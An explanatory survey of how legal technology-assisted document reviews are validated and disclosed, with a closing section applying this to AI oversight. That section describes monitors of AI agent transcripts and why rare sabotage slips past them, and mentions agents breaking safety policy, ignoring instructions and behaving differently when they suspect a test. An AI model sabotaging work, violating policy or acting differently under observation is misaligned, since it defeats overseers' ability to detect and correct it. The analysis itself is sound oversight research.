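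Individual results did depend heavily on the reader, though the differences went in both directions. On request 9, estimated recall fell from 91% to 40% when the independent reader judged the sample instead of the barristers. If the sample had the typical 2,395 documents, those figures imply that the barristers found about two responsive documents in it and the independent reader about 24, so a difference of about 22 judgments would have moved the estimate by 51 percentage points. On request 10, which had no blind sample, the two readers' estimates were 89% and 15%.

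O'Halloran and colleagues want lawyers to stop using the elusion test immediately, but their evidence comes from one case and one tool, and the blind sample depends on one person's idea of relevance. Some check of the discarded documents is also unavoidable, as Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*. Two collections could be identical except that in one of them every discarded document is responsive. Judgments of the selected documents would be the same in both, so they can't set any useful limit on what the review missed. However, a sample of the discarded documents is not enough to measure recall.

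### Sampling every part of the collection

The blind sample in the Irish study followed a method from an American case about the price of chicken. In January 2018, the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litig* (2018), ordered the parties to validate their reviews as follows:

1. Divide the collection into documents marked responsive, documents that people read and rejected, and documents that the software excluded from review.
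2. Draw at random 500 of the documents marked responsive, 500 of the rejected ones and 2,000 of the excluded ones.
3. Mix the 3,000 documents and hide where each came from and how anyone had coded it.
4. Have a lawyer who knows the case judge them all.
5. Scale up the number of responsive documents in each sample to the size of its pile, and divide the number found by the total.

Suppose that in the invented review, people read 20,000 documents, accepted 9,000 and rejected 11,000. If the lawyer makes no mistakes, the samples of accepted, rejected and unread documents should contain about 400, 50 and 40 responsive documents respectively. Scaled up, these counts give estimates of 7,200 responsive documents found, 1,100 wrongly rejected and 2,000 never read. Estimated recall is therefore 70%, plus or minus about five points.

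The reviewers lost 1,100 responsive documents, which replacing the software could not recover. Another 2,000 were lost because of the ranking and the decision to stop, so retraining the reviewers could not recover them.

The order applies the same kind of check to reviews done without software, using 500 accepted and 2,500 rejected documents. It describes recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but the parties must also consider whether the missed documents are important or merely repeat what the review found. Grossman, a co-author of the Irish study, signed the order as special master, an expert the court appointed to manage such disputes.

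The protocol has a large gap at the start because it defines the collection as what remains after keyword searches and other filters, and assumes this collection is adequate. Its recall estimate therefore leaves out any responsive documents the filters removed.

Later courts have adapted the method. In *In re Peanut Farmers Antitrust Litigation* (2020), the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia combined the rejected and excluded documents into one pile. It required a sample from that pile large enough to give a three-point margin of error on recall, but capped the sample at 2,500 documents. In the invented review, a sample of that size would leave a margin of about five points, so the parties couldn't meet the three-point requirement without exceeding the cap. With only one pile, they also can't tell whether the software or the reviewers missed the documents.

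Even a careful sample can give a misleading average. *Vulnerabilities in Discovery Tech* (Guha, Henderson and Zambrano, 2022) describes a dispute between Epic and Apple. Of about 3.8 million documents that Apple had produced, 2.2 million were versions of one automatic email about changes to iTunes content. Epic argued that Apple could exceed 75% recall overall while finding only 57% of the other responsive documents. Suppose every document Apple produced was responsive and it had missed none of the automatic emails. The other 1.6 million documents would then be 57% of about 2.8 million, and overall recall would be 3.8 ÷ 5.0, or 76%. The final order excluded from validation any document that made up more than 2% of the dataset.

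### Signs that a review is finished

These checks come after a review has stopped. To decide when to stop, teams often look at how many responsive documents each new batch contains, as the Irish barristers did. The argument for this is that finding another responsive document eventually isn't worth the cost. If 5% of a batch is responsive, for example, people read about 20 documents to find one. But a low yield doesn't show how many responsive documents remain, because the classifier may be ranking them badly on a difficult topic.

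The "knee" method looks at the whole history of the review. A gain curve plots the number of responsive documents found against the number read. It usually rises steeply and then flattens, and the bend is the knee. If reviewers have read *s* documents and the knee came at document *i*, the method compares the slopes on either side:

ρ = [Rel(i) ÷ i] ÷ [(Rel(s) − Rel(i) + 1) ÷ (s − i)]

The review stops once people have read at least 1,000 documents and ρ, the earlier slope divided by the later one, has reached 156 − min(Rel(s), 150), where Rel(s) is the number of responsive documents found so far. Suppose reviewers found 1,000 responsive documents in the first 2,000 and only 79 in the next 1,000. The slopes are 0.5 and 0.08, so ρ is 6.25. The threshold is 6 because reviewers have found more than 150 responsive documents, so the review stops. If they had found only 100, the threshold would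 be 56. It is higher in that case because a flat stretch is weaker evidence when responsive documents are rare.

Yang and colleagues compared such rules in 450 simulated reviews of news articles, covering 45 topics with ten different starting documents each. None of the rules affected which documents were read next, so each was tested on the same 450 sequences, and any difference in the results comes from the stopping rule. The table shows results for a target of 70% recall. The typical miss is the root-mean-square distance between actual recall and the target. The last column compares the reading required with the least that would have reached the target. For reviews that stopped too soon, the reading required includes the extra documents further down the final ranking that were needed to reach the target.

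| Stopping rule | Typical miss | Reading, as a multiple of the least possible |
|---|---|---|
| First batch with 10% responsive or less | 50 points | 13.7 |
| Same, but wait three more batches | 35 points | 5.2 |
| Read 2,399 documents plus 1.2 for each responsive one found | 26 points | 3.8 |
| Knee | 18 points | 2.4 |
| Estimate from the classifier's probabilities | 21 points | 2.4 |

A bad stopping rule can waste as much reading as a bad training protocol did in Cormack and Grossman's experiment, though the two findings come from different documents and different methods of comparison.

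Yang and colleagues devised the last rule in the table. It adds up the classifier's probabilities of relevance to estimate what share of the responsive documents people have read, and stops when the lower end of a confidence interval reaches the target. Unlike the knee method, which Cormack and Grossman designed for 70% recall, it can aim for any level. But it depends on the probabilities being accurate. Without the confidence interval, the rule tended to stop too late on easy topics and too early on hard ones.

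### Why peeking breaks a guarantee

None of those rules guarantees a given level of recall, but a random sample can if the team uses it properly. Before the review, someone judges which documents in the sample are responsive and hides those judgments from the reviewers. The share of those responsive documents that the reviewers have reached is then an estimate of recall.

Many teams check estimated recall after every batch and stop as soon as it reaches the target. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) shows that such reviews fall short on average. The estimate fluctuates around the true recall, so a team that checks it repeatedly tends to stop when the estimate is too high. In the paper's simplest example, every document is responsive and the team stops once it has reviewed half of a sample of *n* documents. In a large collection, average recall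 is then ½ × n ÷ (n + 1), which is 45% for a sample of ten. The average shortfall shrinks as the sample grows, but any single review still has roughly even odds of missing the target.

Repeating an elusion test causes a similar problem. Some teams sample the unread documents, and if the result is poor, they add the sample to the training set, continue the review and test again. If an inadequate review has a 20% chance of passing each test by luck and doesn't improve between tests, it has a 67% chance of passing at least one of five. Real reviews usually do improve, so the risk is smaller, but a pass on the fifth attempt is still weaker evidence than a pass on the first. The Broiler Chicken order also has parties repeat the validation when a review falls short, and makes no allowance for the number of attempts.

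Lewis and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing the stopping point in advance. For a recall target *t* and a sample with *r* responsive documents, their rule finds the smallest *j* for which

Σ (from k = 0 to j − 1) C(r, k) tᵏ (1 − t)ʳ⁻ᵏ ≥ 0.95

and the review stops when people have reached *j* of the *r* documents. For 80% recall and 50 responsive documents in the sample, *j* is 45. If a review had found only 80% of all responsive documents, it would have reached 45 or more of those 50 less than 5% of the time. The team can check its progress as often as it likes because the number 45 doesn't change.

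The rule works with any software and any order of reading, but it assumes the judgments on the sample are correct. Lewis and colleagues say the lack of valid rules had limited the use of continuous active learning (CAL). The US Justice Department's model agreement, for instance, covers only reviews that stop training before the main reading begins.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari extend the principle to checks after the review. Once a team has used a sample to improve the search, or has even learned from it that the search failed, the team can no longer use that sample to certify the next version. It needs a new sample, or a statistical allowance for repeated tests that it built in from the start.

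They also show how to use two samples to calculate a guaranteed minimum recall. If a sample of 500 accepted documents from the invented review contains 400 responsive ones, and a sample of 1,500 unread documents contains 30, the best estimate of recall is 78%. This leaves aside the documents that reviewers rejected. The guaranteed minimum, at 95% confidence, is only about 71%, because it combines a low estimate of what the review found with a high estimate of what it missed.

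### The cost of overshooting

Exceeding the recall target can add a lot of work, because the last responsive documents are scattered thinly through the ranking and are usually the hardest to find. A small sample makes exceeding the target likely. Each row in this table gives 95% confidence of at least 80% recall under Lewis and colleagues' rule. The average recall follows from their formulas, and the last column assumes that 1% of the collection is responsive.

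| Responsive documents in the sample | Number the review must reach | Average recall at the stop | Documents to read for the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 93% | 1,400 |
| 50 | 45 | 88% | 5,000 |
| 158 | 135 | 85% | 15,800 |
| 457 | 380 | 83% | 45,700 |

When the sample contains 14 responsive documents, the review has to find all of them before it can stop, so a single hard-to-find document or coding error can keep it going almost to the end of the collection. Lewis and colleagues simulated this on nine news topics, with 100 samples of each size. On one common but difficult topic, the worst review using 14 responsive documents ran for 759 of 805 possible batches and required 152,324 document judgments. A sample with 129 responsive documents required the fewest judgments in the worst case on that topic, even though assembling it took far more reading.

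For most of the topics, a larger sample reduced the worst-case review effort, but news about Algeria was an exception. Only 0.24% of articles were relevant, so each additional relevant article in the sample required reading about 410 others. The classifier also ranked the topic so well that the review could find every relevant article within 6,400 documents, which left little overshooting for a larger sample to prevent.

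The parties may also disagree about whether overshooting the target is bad. The requesting party would be happier to receive 90% of the responsive documents than 80%, but Lewis and colleagues point out that a litigant who must hand over 80%, and would rather hand over none, is no happier to hand over 90%.

### Newer ways to decide

Several recent methods are meant to avoid the work of drawing a random sample. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2024) applies one that ecologists use to estimate animal populations. Five classifiers search the same collection separately. If only one classifier has found most of the relevant documents seen so far, with different classifiers finding different ones, many more are probably still missing. The estimated total of relevant documents is n + f₁² ÷ (2f₂), where *n* is the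 number found, f₁ the number that exactly one classifier found, and f₂ the number that exactly two found.

In one example, the classifiers had found 92 relevant papers after people had judged 500 of the 2,481. Forty of the 92 had been found by only one classifier each and 33 by exactly two, so the estimated total was 92 + 40² ÷ (2 × 33), or about 116. The true number was 120, within the 95% interval of 103 to 145. The estimate can't account for a kind of document that all five classifiers overlook. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's proof applies here too, because any method that uses only the documents people have selected needs some assumption about the rest.

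*Combining Counting Processes and Classification Improves a Stopping Rule* (Bin-Hezam and Stevenson, 2023) fits a curve to how often relevant documents appear further down the ranking, using a classifier's predictions for the unread part. On the Enron emails from TREC, with a target of 90% recall, adding the classifier cut the share of documents people had to read from 42.5% to 8.8%, with recall at 97%. But when the researchers trained the classifier without correcting for the rarity of relevant documents, recall dropped to 79%, and the review missed the target on every topic. *A Generalised and Adaptable Reinforcement Learning Stopping Method* (Bin-Hezam, 2025) instead trains a model by trial and reward to decide when to stop. The same model can handle different recall targets and different trade-offs between recall and the amount of reading.

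Two papers from 2026 question whether recall should be the target. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, studied medical reviews that ask whether a diagnostic test is accurate enough to use. Their better rule stops when the 95% confidence interval for the test's accuracy lies entirely above or below a chosen threshold. When the question was whether a test detects at least 75% of cases, the rule left 74% of the documents unread. The documents read included only 42% of the relevant studies, but they led to the same answer as the full evidence 93% of the time.

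A version of the knee method did better on that question, though, leaving 75% of documents unread with 98% agreement. Fletcher and Stevenson's rule had a clearer advantage in identifying when the evidence was too weak to justify stopping. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) proposes rules that also weigh the cost of more reading against its expected value for the decision. Such rules suit an investigator who wants an answer, but not a party in a lawsuit, which has to hand over the documents themselves.

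Some products now let users choose a stopping rule. *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026) describes a browser-based tool for screening research papers. The tool can stop either after a set number of irrelevant records in a row or when a statistical test indicates that the review has reached its recall target. Bron and colleagues report that the first rule often leads to low recall or saves little work. A cautious version of the statistical test, which switches to random sampling near the end, missed its target of 95% recall in 0.59% of simulated reviews but saved an average of 17% of the reading.

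## What the two sides disclose to each other

A validation sample protects the requesting party only if that party learns the result. The responding party picks the filters, trains or instructs the software and decides when to stop. Unless the two sides agree otherwise or a judge intervenes, the requesting party may see only the documents it receives at the end. Lawyers have argued about what else it should see since the first American ruling on technology-assisted review (TAR).

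### What each disclosure would reveal

Guha and colleagues collected search protocols from about two dozen US lawsuits, and what the parties had to share varies widely. In an antitrust case against the National Association of Realtors, a party using TAR had to name the software and its vendor, describe in general terms how it would train the algorithm, say which document sources it was including or leaving out, and explain its quality control. A proposed protocol in *Elmgart v. Ocean Prime* also covered the contents of the seed set and the method of choosing it. The protocol for lawsuits over 3M's earplugs gave the software's version number and required people to review every document that scored above 56 out of 100.

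Each kind of disclosure would expose different mistakes:

| What the responding party discloses | Errors the requesting party could catch | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Search filters | A missing employee, time period or keyword | How many responsive documents the filters removed |
| Responsive training documents | Too narrow a reading of the request | Kinds of document that the trainers never came across |
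| Non-responsive training documents | Responsive documents that the trainers wrongly rejected | How the classifier generalized from them |
| Prompt | A wrong or incomplete description of what matters | How the model applied the description |
| Stopping rule | A rule likely to end the review too early | How many responsive documents remained |
| Validation figures | Low recall, a small sample or repeated testing | Losses from earlier filters, and mistakes by whoever judged the sample |

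Search filters are the easiest disclosure for an outsider to criticize, because the other side may know words that the searchers don't. For example, an opponent who knew the other names for "trap correction" could have spotted the gap in Blair and Maron's queries by reading them.

Most responsive training documents end up in the production anyway, so disclosing them adds little beyond showing which ones were used to train the classifier. The requesting party would never otherwise see the non-responsive ones, and if a lawyer wrongly marks an email as non-responsive, the classifier may learn to reject similar emails. But the responding party least wants to hand over these non-responsive documents, because it believes the other side has no right to them.

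An opponent learns much less from the product's name. In the Irish experiment, an opponent who knew only the name of the provider's tool would not have known about its mixed queue.

The Broiler Chicken order required the parties to give details of what they removed before the search, including particular email domains, and of how their keyword searches treated very common words. It did not require similar detail about the TAR system.

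### Three rulings by Judge Peck

*Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012) was the first US decision to approve TAR, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR*. Andrew Peck, the magistrate judge who wrote it, held that the results of a review matter more than how the software works, although the plaintiffs received far more than the results.

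According to OrcaTec's *Da Silva Moore Plaintiffs Slash and Burn their Way Through eDiscovery* (2012), the defendant, MSL, shared every document it used to train and test the system. The plaintiffs had five days to object after receiving the results of a quality-control sample. If they objected, MSL could delay the final search and review until the two sides or the court had resolved the objection. The paper's author, Roitblat, had led the Verizon study and was by then chief scientist of OrcaTec, a competitor of MSL's software vendor.

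The plaintiffs still challenged Peck's order. As Roitblat saw it, the main disagreement was about how many documents MSL should sample at the end from those the software had rejected. MSL's protocol set the number at 2,399, and the plaintiffs wanted 16,555.

If 0.5% of the rejected documents were responsive, the smaller sample would contain about 12 responsive documents, which would put the true number between 2,600 and 8,700 per million rejected. The larger sample would contain about 83 and narrow the range to between 4,000 and 6,200, but it would require reading another 14,156 documents. Roitblat added that neither sample could measure recall by itself.

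The protocol in *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015), another of Peck's cases, set out what the seed set could contain, how the parties would validate their reviews and when they could stop. It also required them to disclose the non-responsive documents in the seed set. Guha and colleagues point out that both mining companies had to search their own files, so each had to make the same disclosures it demanded of the other. A person suing a large company usually has few files to search and risks much less by demanding full disclosure.

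According to ComplexDiscovery's summary of the three rulings, the responding party could choose the method by the time of *Hyles v. City of New York* (2016). Judges have since let the responding party decide the details of a review as well. In *Livingston v. City of Chicago* (2020), the plaintiffs proposed a stricter protocol and objected to running search terms before TAR. The judge let the city decide both matters.

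These early arguments focused on the seed set, but its importance depends on the training protocol. If training stops before the main reading begins, the training documents determine the ranking that everyone then relies on, and mistakes in them go uncorrected. In continuous active learning (CAL), later judgments usually correct a poor start, as they did in Catalyst's experiment. The opposing party in a CAL review therefore usually learns more from the stopping rule and the validation sample than from the seed set.

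### Search terms and error rates at LinkedIn

Generative AI tools have no seed set to disclose. The first federal ruling on a generative AI tool that made the final decisions about which documents were responsive came in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, an antitrust case brought by LinkedIn subscribers. ComplexDiscovery gives the fullest account.

On May 15, 2026, LinkedIn gave the plaintiffs the 25 search strings it planned to use and told them that Relativity's aiR would then filter out non-responsive documents. When the plaintiffs asked for more information eight days later, LinkedIn replied that there was no training set, that aiR would make the final decisions, and that people would check samples from each category of its results. The tool would examine only the 204,444 documents that matched the search strings.

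The plaintiffs demanded that LinkedIn stop filtering by search terms, run aiR on the complete files of all 19 people whose documents it was searching, and hand over validation figures. The figures included elusion estimates, error rates and the number of people checking the tool's decisions. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler rejected all three demands on June 30.

Beeler treated aiR as a form of TAR, which the parties' existing order on electronic documents already covered. That order required a party to disclose only that it was using TAR. Earlier decisions, including *Livingston*, had allowed parties to apply search terms before TAR, and Beeler wrote that the plaintiffs "did not argue or show that LinkedIn's 25 search strings were deficient" (quoted in DLA Piper, 2026). Processing everything would also have been expensive, because two people's files alone came to about 800 gigabytes.

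Beeler denied the request for the validation figures because courts disfavor "discovery on discovery", meaning demands for information about how the other side searched. A party that wants such information must first identify a specific deficiency in what it received.

That requirement is hard to meet. Only LinkedIn can estimate elusion, the measurement designed to find gaps, because only LinkedIn has the rejected documents. The plaintiffs would have to find a gap without that estimate. ComplexDiscovery suggests comparing the production with other sources, and looking for people whose files are missing and for conversations that break off. These methods can reveal a missing reply to an email the plaintiffs already have, but they are much less likely to reveal a whole topic the plaintiffs have never heard of.

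The plaintiffs had a similar difficulty when they objected to the search strings. They could check the strings for missing words, but the best evidence that a string was deficient would be a sample of the documents that didn't match it, and LinkedIn held those too.

Even if the plaintiffs had obtained the elusion estimates, the figures would probably have covered only the 204,444 documents that matched the strings, not the responsive documents that the strings had missed. Losses would have been harder to see at the filter than at the other disputed stage.

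Beeler left the question of the filter partly open. eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery* (2026) reports that the judge ordered the two sides to discuss the search strings and allowed the plaintiffs to return to court if they could not agree. The ruling does not bind other courts. Nobody in the case challenged the plan to let aiR make the final decisions, so Beeler didn't have to rule on whether a language model makes them well enough.

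The main practical lesson lawyers drew was to settle disclosure in advance. WilmerHale's *Old Rules, New Tools* (2026) advises parties who want validation figures to require them in their protocol before discovery begins. Some already do. ACEDS's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) mentions *James v. Cerebras Systems*, in which the parties agreed on a protocol that treats generative AI as its own category of document review. Such agreements depend on bargaining power, though, and a requesting party with few documents of its own has little to offer in return.

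### The prompts behind an expert's opinion

A federal court in Connecticut ordered much fuller disclosure in the same year. The Conservation Law Foundation (CLF), an environmental group, is suing Shell companies over a fuel terminal in New Haven. Its expert witness is Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard. Her research assistant, a computational scientist, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to narrow down the documents she would read. Oreskes testified to using "AI as a sieve", according to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026).

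Shell asked for the prompts, and on May 18, 2026, Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish ordered CLF to disclose any that Oreskes or her team had used in producing the report. According to Arnold & Porter's *Emerging Framework on AI Prompts, Privilege and Discovery* (2026), the reasoning was that the other side may examine an expert's methods, and using AI to narrow a set of documents is one of those methods. CLF relied on the two sides' 2024 agreement on which expert materials to exchange, but the agreement did not mention AI. Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness’s AI Prompts* (2026) describes the order as apparently the first of its kind in a federal court.

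District Judge Vernon Oliver put the order on hold while he considered CLF's objections, then upheld it in full in November in *Conservation Law Foundation v. Equilon Enterprises*. He added a second reason, which was that Rule 26(a)(2)(B) requires an expert's report to include the basis for the expert's opinions, and prompts that determine which documents the expert reads are part of that basis. CLF has until December 18, 2026, to comply.

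Arnold & Porter's *Court Rules Experts AI Prompts Are Fair Game Under Rule 26* (2026) explains that prompts can show what an expert's team assumed and how it chose documents. They can also reveal a mismatch between what the team told the model to find and what the expert says the documents show. For example, if the team told the model to find only documents in which a company admitted knowing about a risk, the expert could not use the results to show that such documents were typical.

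Shell may not get much from its victory, because a disclosure order can't recover choices that nobody wrote down. CLF told Shell in August 2025 that nobody had stored the experimental prompts. When CLF sought to delay the order, it argued that it could not disclose material that did not exist, according to E&E News' *Climate lawsuit hints at how courts may treat AI*. Minerva26 says no complete record survives.

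The Connecticut and LinkedIn rulings are compatible because they concern different duties. A responding party's lawyer certifies that a reasonable inquiry supports the response, and under *Schulte* the requesting party must point to a problem before it can investigate further. Under the rules, an expert witness who wants a court to rely on an opinion must show its basis from the start.

The requests also differed. LinkedIn's opponents wanted error rates and, according to ComplexDiscovery, did not ask for the prompts. According to The Initial Report (2026), Farrish's order did not decide whether prompts written by lawyers are discoverable. So neither ruling settles whether a responding party must disclose a prompt its lawyers wrote to search its own files.

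A prompt would also be more useful to Shell than to LinkedIn's opponents. Oreskes's team used AI to narrow down a set of documents that a party had already produced. If Shell was that party, it has the whole set and could run the same prompts to see what the model left out. LinkedIn's opponents could read a prompt and criticize its wording, but they couldn't run it on files they don't have.

From January 1, 2027, a new California law will require lawyers to tell the court when they have used generative AI for documents they submit, according to Arnold & Porter's *California's New AI Law* (2026). The law doesn't specify how much use triggers the duty or what the statement must contain. A bare statement that a lawyer used AI would reveal none of the errors in the table above.

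### What training documents can prove

The responding party has good reasons to keep its methods to itself. It knows its own files, including who worked on what and which words they used, so it is often better placed than its opponent to choose a search method. Disclosing any choice also lets the opponent dispute it, at both sides' expense. Some choices may be protected work product, which is material that a party or its lawyers prepare for a lawsuit. A prompt that describes the most damaging kind of email, for instance, could reveal what the lawyers fear. Arnold & Porter says courts judge claims of protection for AI prompts by the usual tests, such as whether the material reflects a lawyer's mental processes.

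Roitblat, writing about *Da Silva Moore*, argued that training documents provide no information about how the software works and are useful only for judging the honesty or competence of whoever trained it. He doubted that parties should generally have to share them.

He was right that training documents are a poor test of software. But Webber and Pickens found that the choice of trainer affects the ranking, so the trainer's competence is worth checking. Training documents can also show how the trainer interpreted the request, which is a separate matter from honesty or competence. Barnett and Godjevac's seven groups applied the same manual in very different ways.

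Validation figures can hide a disagreement about which documents are responsive. Suppose a party reads a request narrowly, trains its software accordingly, and has the same lawyers judge the validation sample. It can honestly report high recall because it never counts the documents that only its opponent would call responsive. The opponent would have to see some of the documents the party rejected to discover the disagreement. Those could come from the training set or the validation sample, and the validation sample would also show what the finished review missed.

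The requesting party's case for disclosure is strongest for filters, since a validation sample drawn after filtering can't include the documents the filter removed. A list of search terms also reveals little about confidential files. The requesting party has less reason to demand the seed set in a CAL review, where those documents may be sensitive and have little effect on the outcome.

These arguments rest on reasoning and court cases, not on experiments that vary what the parties disclose and measure recall. Studies of reviewers and stopping rules show that serious errors occur in places the requesting party can't see. They don't show that opposing lawyers would notice the errors if they could look there, or that a responding party would search more carefully because somebody might check. Disclosure could make a review worse if it led a party to choose a simple method because it was easier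 to defend.

Deliberate abuse of TAR is possible, but Guha and colleagues conclude that sound review processes can largely prevent it.

### Proving that nothing is missing

The requesting party can't confirm that a production is complete without seeing some documents to which it has no right. Dong, Hartline and Vijayaraghavan's *Classification Protocols with Minimal Disclosure* (2022) works out the smallest number it would need to see, under idealized conditions. The method relies on a third party that both sides trust, which could be a company that already stores the documents or a service run by the courts:

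1. The responding party gives all its documents to the third party and says which ones it considers responsive.
2. The third party checks whether a classifier of an agreed type could separate those documents perfectly from the rest. If not, the requesting party receives everything.
3. If so, the third party looks for *critical* documents. A supposedly non-responsive document is critical if a classifier could label it responsive and still agree with all the other labels.
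4. The requesting party receives the critical documents and the supposedly responsive ones, and judges them all.
5. If the two sides disagree about a document, a court decides.
6. The third party then hands over every document that could still be responsive, given the labels that the parties or the court have settled.

In a simple example, ten documents sit at positions 1 to 10 on a line, and documents 8, 9 and 10 are responsive. A classifier is a single cut with all the responsive documents on one side. If the responding party is honest, only document 7 is critical, because moving the cut one place to the left would make 7 responsive without changing any other label. The requesting party receives documents 7 to 10 and agrees that 7 is not responsive. Documents 1 to 6 then can't be responsive either, so the requesting party doesn't need to see them.

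If the responding party hides document 8 by claiming that only 9 and 10 are responsive, document 8 becomes the critical one. The requesting party sees it and objects, and the court rules that it is responsive. The requesting party now knows that 8, 9 and 10 are responsive but has no confirmed example of a non-responsive document. The cut could be anywhere to the left of 8, so the third party has to hand over all ten. Hiding document 10 would fail even sooner, because no single cut puts 8 and 9 on the responsive side and 10 on the non-responsive side.

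The responding party therefore does best by telling the truth. Dong and colleagues prove this in general for linear classifiers, which separate documents with a line, a plane or the equivalent in more dimensions. They also prove that no method can guarantee completeness while showing the requesting party fewer documents. If the requesting party never saw document 7, it couldn't tell from the documents it did see whether 7 was responsive.

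The proof assumes that both sides can recognize a responsive document, that a court can settle any disagreement, and that a perfect linear classifier exists. The responding party must also give the third party every document. Dong and colleagues consider this a weaker demand than today's duty to hand over the responsive ones, because it requires no judgment and so gives the party no excuse for failing to comply. It would eliminate hidden search filters, but LinkedIn would have had to process several terabytes of files.

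Real reviewers would violate the other assumptions. If the responding party honestly judged document 8 to be non-responsive and the court disagreed, it would lose the privacy of all ten documents, just as if it had lied. A single mistaken label on document 10 would have the same effect. Such disagreements would be common, as they were among Barnett and Godjevac's groups. Dong and colleagues leave for future research the case where no perfect classifier exists.

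The number of critical documents can also become very large. If three documents sit at the corners of a triangle, a straight line can separate any one from the other two. If one is responsive, either of the others could be too, so the requesting party has to see all three. Text classifiers use thousands of features, each adding a dimension, and with enough features a linear classifier can fit almost any set of labels. A perfect classifier, which the proof requires, is then more likely to exist, but nearly every non-responsive document also becomes critical. The smallest disclosure that proves completeness could therefore be close to the whole collection.

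Dong and colleagues also describe a version for collections too large for people to label in full. The third party draws a sample, and the two sides follow the same steps for those documents. The requesting party then trains a classifier on the labels it receives, and the third party uses it to select documents from the whole collection. With a suitable algorithm, such as a support vector machine that separates the classes perfectly, the result is the same as training on the full labeled sample. But the classifier can miss responsive documents outside the sample if it has learned the wrong boundary. The guarantee of completeness covers only the documents that people labeled, so the parties would still need to validate the rest.

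## How far the legal evidence applies to the oversight of AI systems

Some results from legal document review should also hold when people use AI to oversee AI, because the two tasks are alike in many ways. Other results depend on features that only lawsuits have, such as an opponent who can object to a party's search terms and take the objection to a judge. A company that searches its own AI systems' records for misconduct usually has no such opponent.

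### From a collection to a log

Leading AI developers run large numbers of agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks, such as writing and testing software, largely on their own. Each session leaves a transcript of what the agent did. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) gathers what developers have published about how they check these transcripts. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, monitoring models flag about 100,000 transcripts a week as possibly harmful. Automated filters and AI-written summaries narrow these down, and people read about 50. One or two in every thousand transcripts are flagged, so people read at most about one transcript in a million.

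The parts of a document review correspond to parts of this process:

| Document review | Oversight of AI |
|---|---|
| Collection of documents | Log of an AI system's actions or outputs |
| Request for documents | Policy stating what counts as misconduct or error |
| Responsive document | Case of misconduct or error |
| Classifier | Monitoring model |
| Seed set or prompt | Known examples of misconduct, or the monitor's instructions |
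| Reviewers with the final say | Staff who decide whether a flag is a real problem |
| Elusion test | Reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts |
| Responding party | Developer that monitors its own system |
| Requesting party | Regulator or outside evaluator, if there is one |

A log can be worth searching even when the agent's results look fine. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes a study of web agents that had to follow a written safety policy while managing code repositories and making online purchases. The agents broke the policy in nearly 40% of the tasks they completed successfully, and a task-success score would not show these violations.

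Several of the lawyers' problems also arise in overseeing AI systems. Serious cases are rare, so accuracy is as poor a measure for a monitor as for a document reviewer. People can disagree about what counts as misconduct, as Barnett and Godjevac's seven groups did about which documents were responsive. Losses also compound across the monitor, the automated filter and the human reviewer, as they do across the stages of a document review.

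A developer's interests are more mixed than a litigant's. A litigant gains nothing from finding an email that hurts its case, whereas a developer wants to know if an agent is damaging its code. But a serious finding could delay a product or attract regulators, so the developer has more reason to search than to publish what it finds. Pistillo and colleagues say that companies disclose such information voluntarily, sporadically and using measures they choose themselves. The developer also writes the policy, which serves the same purpose as a document request, whereas in litigation the requesting party drafts the request.

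### Where the comparison weakens

The rarest target in Cormack and Grossman's experiments made up 0.25% of the collection. Ordinary errors by AI agents are far more common. *Wink* (2026), which describes a system for correcting coding agents, reports that its detector found faults, such as ignoring instructions and getting stuck in loops, in 29.2% of 42,807 real sessions. At that rate, even a random sample would contain many examples.

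Deliberate sabotage might occur in one transcript in a million, and at that rate the lawyers' methods of checking stop working. Suppose that agents produce 100 million transcripts a week, of which 100 show serious misconduct, and the monitor flags 100,000, including 80 of the 100. Its recall is 80%, but fewer than one in a thousand flagged transcripts shows serious misconduct. People who reviewed fifty random flags a week would see a real case about once every 25 weeks, so the result depends heavily on how the flags are filtered before people review them.

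An elusion test would reveal almost nothing, because the 20 missed cases are scattered among 99.9 million unflagged transcripts. Someone would have to read about five million of those transcripts to expect to find one missed case. A sample of 2,395, the size O'Halloran and colleagues called typical, would probably contain no misconduct even if the monitor had missed 2,000 cases.

Developers can instead plant known cases of misconduct and count how many the monitor and the staff catch. Pistillo and colleagues warn that such tests probably overstate detection, because people and AI models both behave differently when they suspect a test. The tests also measure recall only for the kinds of misconduct developers thought to plant.

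An overseer of AI systems may have no real examples of misbehaviour to start from. In document review, a keyword search usually supplies the first responsive documents, and the review of Matter 203 failed when a random seed set contained only two responsive documents. *Hodoscope* (2026) describes a tool for finding misbehaviour that nobody has defined in advance. The tool compares groups of agents and shows people the behaviour that is unusually common in one group. In three tests, people using it found a confirmed problem within the first four actions they examined, with 6 to 23 times less effort than random sampling. However, random sampling is a weak baseline, and a fault that every group shared would not stand out.

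Emails also stay the same when lawyers search them, but an AI system may change while it is being overseen. A developer can replace the model, and Pistillo and colleagues cite evidence that models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour. Finished logs don't change, so in principle reviewers can still use a sample of last month's transcripts to measure what the monitor missed that month, but they can't use it to show that the monitor will work on next month's model. A monitor built around the old model's misconduct could have the same weakness as Silcock and Löwe's classifier, which misclassified, with high confidence, kinds of hate speech that were missing from its seed set.

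Some checks on AI systems also have to happen before the system acts. In a document review, people can rank the whole collection and work down from the top, and a responsive document found late still counts. A monitor that must stop an agent from deleting a database can't wait to compare that action with later ones. It needs a cut-off set in advance, and often nobody has time to review its decision, which makes this an unfiltered review in Cormack and Grossman's terms.

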